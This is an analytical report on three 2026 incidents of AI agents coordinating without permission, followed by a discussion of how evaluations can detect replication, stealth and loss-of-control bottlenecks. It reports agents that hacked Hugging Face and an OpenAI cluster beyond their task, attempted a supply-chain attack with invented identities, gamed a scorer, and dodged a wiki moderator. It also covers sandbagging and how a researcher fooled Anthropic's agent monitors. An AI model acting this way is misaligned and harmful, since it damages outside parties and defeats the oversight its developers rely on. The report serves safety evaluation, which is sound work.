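In three incidents in 2026, agents did skilled technical work and cooperated without permission, but they often misjudged their situation. Their poor judgment didn't reliably prevent harm. Because of it, agents in two of the incidents went after outside targets that would probably not have helped them, and they got into Hugging Face and took private data. No agent tried to survive for long against people determined to remove it, so the incidents hardly tested stealth or persistence.

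### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

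On 8 July, one of the agents left a request for help where other agents could find it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also reports that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging.

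Their motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR used AI to sort the transcripts and didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

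The agents didn't need any of this information. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But they had read that the scorer also checks how an agent obtained its flag, which is true of the published benchmark but not of OpenAI's version. They spent days trying to fool this check, and OpenAI found that the work did not improve their scores.

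The agents could break into another company without much strategic judgment, and better judgment would probably have kept them from attacking Hugging Face. Strategic judgment may still be a bottleneck for months of secret sabotage.

Early on 12 July, before anyone intervened, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all eleven leading coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the runs.

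OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents in training had left their first known message for one another on 12 May, 68 days before that alert, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. New agents had a board running again by 8 July, so the model still tended to create such boards after the messages were deleted.

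### Did numbers make up for individual weakness?

METR believes the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

If one agent finds a way into a system, that can be enough to let all the others in. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, the same agent found a way to read files from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to build on it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

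The group could also continue a project after an agent ran out of resources. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this new agent.

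Most importantly, the group could survive mistakes that would have ended a lone agent's run. For experiments likely to end a run, coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they had already ruined their own chances. One volunteer tried to make its machine restart and never came back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

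An experiment might work 10% of the time and otherwise end the run of the agent that tries it. If twenty agents volunteer to try it and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. As with one agent's repeated attempts, the advantage shrinks if failures alert defenders.

Having many agents helped less when they all made the same mistake. When one agent wrongly predicted the next wave of machine restarts, others soon pointed out the error. But the agents on the board never corrected their shared mistake about the scorer. They had relied on the same published description, and none learned its score because each run ended when the agent submitted an answer. Some agents set up their machines to report back after their runs ended, which revealed part of the command that ran the scorer but didn't correct the misunderstanding.

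Working together also created problems. Agents overwrote each other's files, and some ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then treated their silence as agreement. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So a group of agents can override its members' caution as well as correct their mistakes.

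A large group should also find it harder to keep a secret. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of telling a human, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would do so. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. This gives developers little reason to expect that some copies of a model will report the others.

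The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

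### A supply-chain attack during a British test

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later in July depended much less on numbers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to hack into. It ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure their full ability, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

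In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. It submitted the code to an open-source project, researched its maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept it. Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent then tried to cover its tracks and discredit Demir from another fake account, SC Media reports, but the maintainer refused the code.

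NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that the agent had searched the web for terms from its task and mistaken an unrelated project for part of the challenge. As in the Hugging Face incident, the agent attacked an outsider because of a mistaken belief, and success would probably not have helped it with its task.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

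The agent was persistent and could improvise. When people challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. This is some evidence that agents can respond to an opponent, but not that they do it well. The agent was weak at deceiving people who were already suspicious.

That weakness may be poor protection against repeated attempts. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. If a similar attempt fooled 5% of maintainers, independent attempts on 50 projects would have a 92% chance of fooling at least one. In practice, GitHub might notice the pattern and remove the accounts first.

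Agents that AISI was testing separately still found ways to work together. One left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the behaviour came from an Anthropic model, so unsanctioned cooperation is not limited to models trained by OpenAI.

### The German wiki

The third incident began before the attack on Hugging Face but became public later. OpenAI agents taking a timed test exchanged answers on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names. The number of names is only a rough estimate of the number of agents, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

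TechSpot reports that the board let agents answer some questions almost immediately because other agents had already done the research. It also spread techniques quickly. One agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another said it had worked.

A human moderator responded first. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents started posting on 24 May and the moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" so that these would be deleted last.

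The backups were a sensible response to the moderator, but the moderator was an easy opponent whose actions followed a simple pattern. The backups did not protect the agents from their developer. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, and resumed only briefly on 1 and 2 July.

The public heard nothing until outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had known about the German case for weeks.

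Volunteers soon began looking for other sites. One gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and phrases the wiki agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and many remain unconfirmed and unattributed. The agents had left recognisable traces in public, but outsiders took more than two months to find them.

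### Agents that weren't trying to survive

In all three incidents, the organisation that started the agents could also switch them off. OpenAI's agents used an outside company's computers as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and data, not a copy of the model running elsewhere.

July's events fit fairly well with METR's finding in May that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The events barely tested whether agents could sustain one under investigation, because nobody was investigating for most of that time.

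The agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about avoiding human notice. At least 96 of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately falsified in small, obvious tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. The agents may have been able to hide better than this, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more careful deception.

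Some of the best evidence of the agents' weakness comes from the last hours of the attack. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one remaining agent attributed the error to maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait for the service to recover. An agent with a good understanding of defenders would at least have suspected that it had been found. Only stragglers were left by then, so their mistakes may not be typical.

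Better monitoring might have ended the incident much sooner. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and the agents had not been trying to keep their plans out of their reasoning.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many people took the incidents as early signs that developers were losing control. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) used the same phrase and warned that essential systems would be in danger if researchers can't stop models from "going rogue". Thomas Larsen, who helped write the wiki report and the forecast *AI 2027*, told Axios that he had not expected such egregious misbehaviour so soon.

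In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) was most worried that agents kept inventing ways to communicate, which he thought could help them form groups and develop misaligned goals of their own. The Hugging Face transcripts offer some support for this concern, since some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked to increase the group's access and abilities.

Others, including Alan Woodward, who objected to the phrase "running amok", see software that pursued the goal people gave it, in tests that people had failed to isolate. AISI stresses that its agents didn't escape from anything, because it had deliberately connected them to the internet. Out-Law adds that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins went further, telling Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that OpenAI's disclosure was "a PR announcement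 first and a mea culpa second".

Poor isolation let the agents reach outside systems, but it doesn't explain why they carried on when they knew they shouldn't. ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. At AISI, some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

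Nearly everything the agents did was aimed at passing a test, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they wanted freedom or power. The Hugging Face agents also only partly fit the definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the runs and knew they were going on, but didn't know that the agents had organised themselves or what they were attacking.

The dispute matters more for predicting when agents will attack than for judging what they can do. OpenAI later found that the internal software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which supports the view that the test conditions largely caused the attacks. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

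## How can evaluations track the bottlenecks?

Evaluators can list a scenario's steps, identify the ones an agent cannot bypass, and test those often enough to notice progress before agents master them. This works well while models fail by a wide margin, but less well for stealth and strategic judgment. A few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks those skills, and a model that has them might fail on purpose.

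### Mapping the scenario

The map should include every step the scenario requires and any other way of getting past it. For replication, the experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest something like this:

| Step | Another way past it | Value as a rule-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model's own weights | Spread an open model instead | Low |
| Earn money for computing power | Break into other people's machines | Low |
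| Get a copy running | None | Low now, because the best models usually succeed |
| Keep copies running while defenders remove them | None known | High, but few tests exist |

A test of whether agents can earn money would be easy to build, but agents could keep failing it while spreading by other means. A test meant to rule out replication should now focus on persistence and include defenders who respond.

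Google DeepMind used a similar method to decide which hacking tests to run. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and draws up seven typical attack chains. It then uses expert estimates and records of past breaches to identify the stages that took attackers the most time, effort or expertise. It selects tests for those stages and proposes combining the results into one score for how much a model reduces the time, effort and expertise an attacker needs.

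The mapping showed that most existing tests measured whether a model could exploit a flaw, while few covered evasion or persistence.

Two parts of the method need to change for an agent acting alone. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it required a lot of resources from attackers, but such a stage wouldn't stop an agent that could use a less demanding alternative. Combining the results into one score, such as an average, could also hide a step that the agent can't do at all.

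### Setting the pass mark

If evaluations set the pass mark at the success rate an AI would need to usually complete a scenario, they can miss agents that would sometimes complete it. Suppose a scenario has five required steps that succeed independently. For an 80% chance of completing all five, an AI needs a success rate of about 96% at each step (0.8^(1/5)). With that pass mark, an agent that succeeds only 60% of the time at each step would fail all five tests but still complete the scenario about 8% of the time.

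The pass mark should instead be the lowest success rate that would worry the developer. If the developer wants the chance of the whole scenario to stay below 1%, it can show that the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time at a step that has no substitute. The limit has to be lower if the agent can try many times, because an agent that succeeds at 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

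Low success rates take a lot of testing to establish. If an agent fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

where the approximation works for large n. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, and six failures rule out only success rates above 39%. It takes 59 failures to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%. At $2,600 per run, the price of one attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest tasks, 299 runs would cost about $780,000.

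Testers can save money by making the test easier than the real task, for example by giving the agent hints, practice attempts and a weak monitor to evade. An agent that still fails would be very unlikely to evade a good monitor on its first try, so a few dozen failures on the easy test may be more convincing than the same number on a realistic one. This works only if the easy test is actually easier, which is harder to guarantee when the agent might recognise it as a test.

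### Rule-outs that worked and rule-outs that didn't

In November 2025, a general measure was still enough to rule out autonomous replication. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, both for replication and for automating AI research. The top of that range was less than six hours and the scenarios seemed to require weeks of work, so METR didn't need to know exactly which step the model would fail at.

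Seven months later, that kind of argument had become much harder to make. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
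|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. This approach was reasonable for a model that was probably close to its rivals, but it would be a poor way to detect one that had jumped ahead of them.

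OpenAI applied the logic of a rule-out test more strictly to hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The lack of convincing evidence that Astra couldn't carry out a critical attack was enough for OpenAI to raise the alarm.

This way of deciding will produce false alarms. They take up a developer's time and lead to some unnecessary safeguards, which is usually much better than missing a real capability. But if almost every new model sets off the alarm, the test no longer helps the developer decide which models need the most attention.

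### Single steps or the whole chain?

Component tests, such as those in RepliBench, check one step at a time. They require fairly few resources, so testers can run them many times and see which skill is missing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete a bottleneck assessment in a few days to a couple of weeks.

An agent could pass every component test and still be unable to complete the scenario. Tests usually start with a clean machine and clear instructions, whereas in a real attempt the agent has to work with whatever its earlier steps left behind. For example, it might get a copy of itself running in one test and stay hidden in another, even though it installed the copy in the first test too clumsily for anyone to hide.

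End-to-end tests, which the Forum calls threat simulations, can catch this kind of failure. Their main advantage is that testers don't need to know the bottlenecks beforehand. If agents repeatedly fail in a realistic simulation, the developer has evidence that the scenario is beyond their current abilities, even if it has mapped the bottlenecks incorrectly.

An end-to-end test gives little warning that an agent is becoming dangerous. An agent that succeeds at each of five independent steps half the time completes all five only 3% of the time. With an 80% success rate at each step, it completes all five 33% of the time, and with 90%, 59% of the time. Tests of the individual steps would show this improvement long before the end-to-end score became alarming.

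An early failure also hides what the agent could have done later. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4 copied the weights in only 22% of attempts, so most attempts didn't test whether it could start a copy. Testers can have a stronger agent or a person complete the early steps, then let the agent being tested take over. Its success rate from each handover point is close to the conditional probability used in the multiplication formula.

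Realistic tests can be dangerous, as AISI found when it connected agents to the internet. Testing on simulated services is safer, but an agent may notice the simulation or fail because of a fault in it. The Forum warns that simulations can also make a scenario too easy by removing real-world obstacles.

Simulating every scenario for every model is too expensive to be practical. Developers could run component tests on each new model and reserve full simulations for models that pass. They could also occasionally run a full simulation with a weaker model to check whether the bottlenecks were identified correctly. If that model completes the scenario despite failing a supposedly essential component test, either the step was not a bottleneck or the pass mark was too high.

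### How much warning would a developer get?

Suppose a scenario needs 80% success at a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Public models' 27-hour horizon at 50% success implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours if the failure rate is constant. If horizons keep doubling every D months, the time until models reach the target is

months = D × log₂(target ÷ horizon today)

With D = 3.6, this is 3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 8.7), or about 15 months. Here is how the answer changes with the assumptions:

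| Assumption | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 15 |
| Scenario needs only 50% success | 9 |
| Every horizon is really 2.3 times longer | 11 |
| 80% horizon today is 4.9 hours | 18 |
| Every horizon is really 2.3 times shorter | 20 |
| Horizons double every seven months | 30 |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | 34 |
| Real work is 33 times shorter and doubles every seven months | 65 |

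ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move the date by only about four months in either direction, because the horizons grow exponentially. The doubling time matters more. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or roughly one every seven months, and a return to that pace would double the wait.

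The factor of 33 comes from Naam's comparison of benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's internal research tasks. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. If a scenario resembles those research tasks, the developer may have years. Assuming so would be risky because many steps of replication look more like METR's software tasks.

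The 80% success requirement is too lenient for a safety decision. Today's agents already have about a 1% chance of completing the month-long task if the failure rate is constant, 10% if it declines and 19% under METR's logistic curve. A developer that wanted to act before the chance reached 10% might have three months left, or might already be too late.

These forecasts also determine how often to test. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level and then improves until the next test, and the developer needs more time after that to respond. To allow for this, the alarm level should be

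alarm = target ÷ 2^((months between tests + months to respond) ÷ D)

If safeguards take three months to put in place, a company that tests once a year should raise the alarm when models reach an 80% horizon of about 9 hours, which is almost exactly the current level. Testing every three months would let it wait until 53 hours, and testing every month would let it wait until 77. Allowing for horizons 2.3 times longer than measured would lower the threshold for testing every three months to 23 hours.

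METR needs at least one or two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, so monthly tests would be hard to sustain with current methods. Testing every three months looks more realistic, with extra tests whenever a much stronger model, a better scaffold or a new set of permissions is introduced. The extra tests matter because progress comes in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, up from five.

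The calculation also starts from public models. If a company's internal models are four months ahead, it has four months less.

Forecasts of this kind can work reasonably well. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. But the November figure was up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, which was close to her original guess. Published results on stealth and strategic judgment are too sparse for a similar forecast.

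### Did the model really fail?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, giving it realistic tools and working with the staff who trained it to get the model's best performance. METR adjusts its scaffold on a small set of tasks, then runs the agent on a separate, larger set so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the tasks used in the test.

Better tools may appear later, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin or giving each result an expiry date. The margin may need to be large, since two settings changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a new scaffold tripled a model's time horizon, the gain would equal nearly six months of progress at the current rate, but there would be no new model to prompt another test.

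Sandbagging is harder to deal with, especially in tests of stealth, where extra training may create the skill that testers want to measure. The Forum advises investigating surprisingly low scores and comparing a model's answers across tests, but a model that sandbags consistently could pass both checks.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing their defences with a person in place of the model. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that has to reason in text.

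This experiment measured, without relying on a model's honesty, how much skill it takes to get past the defences. It suggests that Anthropic's monitoring depended heavily on readable reasoning, so the monitoring would protect much less against a model that could plan without writing anything down. One researcher's attempt can't show how well a model would do, since a model may have different strengths and can try thousands of times.

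Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol far less often mentioned that it was being tested than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without writing it down.

Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't show whether this has happened, because testers need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

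Testers can at least vary how obvious a test is and see whether the results change, as peralice did with Fable 5.2. A large difference is evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a small one is less informative because the model may have recognised both versions. Tasks taken from a company's own work should be harder to recognise as tests.

### Old tests and new routes

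A benchmark stops being useful for ruling out danger once models do well on it, and it becomes imprecise even earlier. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the current pace, models would take more than a year to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top. Running the same test every month would do little to narrow the interval.

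Evaluators can respond by building harder tests, as METR did for its November update. This takes time, so they need to start before models master the old ones. Breaking a difficult task into parts and giving partial credit may also help, because it would reveal progress on tasks no model can yet complete. Until harder tests are ready, it is safer to treat a saturated test as one the model has passed.

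Making a test harder won't help if agents no longer need the skill it measures. An evaluator who had mapped the summer's OpenAI test as a problem for one agent at a time would have missed the message board, which let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered. Evaluators therefore need to update their maps of the bottlenecks after incidents and whenever agents get new tools or permissions.

Evaluators can also look directly for routes they have missed. They could ask a separate team to complete the scenario without the supposedly essential skill, and remove that skill from the list of bottlenecks if the team succeeds. Open-ended tasks may also reveal unexpected methods. METR gave agents eight such tasks for its company assessment, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

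### How the official frameworks treat autonomy

AI companies and regulators measure quite different things. Google DeepMind comes closest to tracking bottlenecks. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework define levels of "instrumental reasoning" based on whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning at the lower level, but this would no longer be enough at the higher level. DeepMind presented this as an early approach. It also set separate levels for speeding up and automating AI research.

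OpenAI relies more on a model's general level of capability. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement, with a critical threshold of roughly the ability to fully automate AI research. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, sandbagging, replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group of research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Several of the most likely bottlenecks therefore had no thresholds.

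In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic now depends mostly on overall judgment. It began writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models so that it wouldn't rely solely on assessing whether they had crossed a capability threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for the contents, timing and outside review of its risk reports.

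The policy still has thresholds for high-stakes sabotage and automated research, but the commitments they trigger are fairly loose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the sabotage threshold, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the research threshold, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap. For chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, the policy commits Anthropic to specific protections, including access controls and security measures.

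Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's judgments about automated research. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such a threshold isn't much use as a warning if experts still disagree months later about whether models have crossed it.

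The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, combines these approaches. It requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and lists self-replication and deception as possible causes. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by measurable capabilities, and judges whether the overall risk is acceptable. Companies generally have to update their reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would more than triple in six months.

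OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar category. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. This definition covers routes to loss of control that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't specify what testers should measure.

A threshold for one skill is easy to check, but an agent can easily bypass it. A general threshold may catch an unexpected skill, but it can also flag a model that is still very poor at stealth. Overall judgment can account for both problems, but outsiders can't easily check it unless the company commits to which results would change its conclusion. Anthropic did this for its main stealth test in February 2026 but not in April.

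### Assessing the company instead of the model

Most evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. This timing makes sense for misuse by the public, but an agent can sabotage its developer or start a rogue deployment while the model is still internal. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in 2025 and called for better internal monitoring, disclosure of dangerous capabilities and stronger whistleblower protections.

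METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies over a one-month period, using their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

Assessing a whole company on a fixed schedule suits bottlenecks better than testing a single model, because how much stealth an agent needs depends on the company's monitoring, and which capabilities it can do without depends on its permissions. A company-wide assessment can account for both, and for models working together. The fixed schedule also makes it harder for a strong internal model to go unexamined for months.

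The schedule has to be frequent, though. METR published its November update eight months after the assessment period ended. At the current pace, time horizons would have grown nearly fivefold in that time.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three parts. Assessors examine a company's internal incidents and consider whether training might be hiding worse misalignment. They ask whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. They also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which would help decide how soon to test again.

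Company assessments depend on companies' cooperation, which limited the first one, a pilot by METR. Participants could leave at any point without METR announcing it and could redact private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't consider particularly relevant to the main conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

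Giving evaluators greater access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, partly because Anthropic couldn't publish information that might help malicious actors or competitors. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

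Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove wrong. Companies could base such claims on bottleneck tests. For example, a company might state that its agents complete a particular covert task less than 5% of the time, publish the number of attempts, and give the date of the next test.
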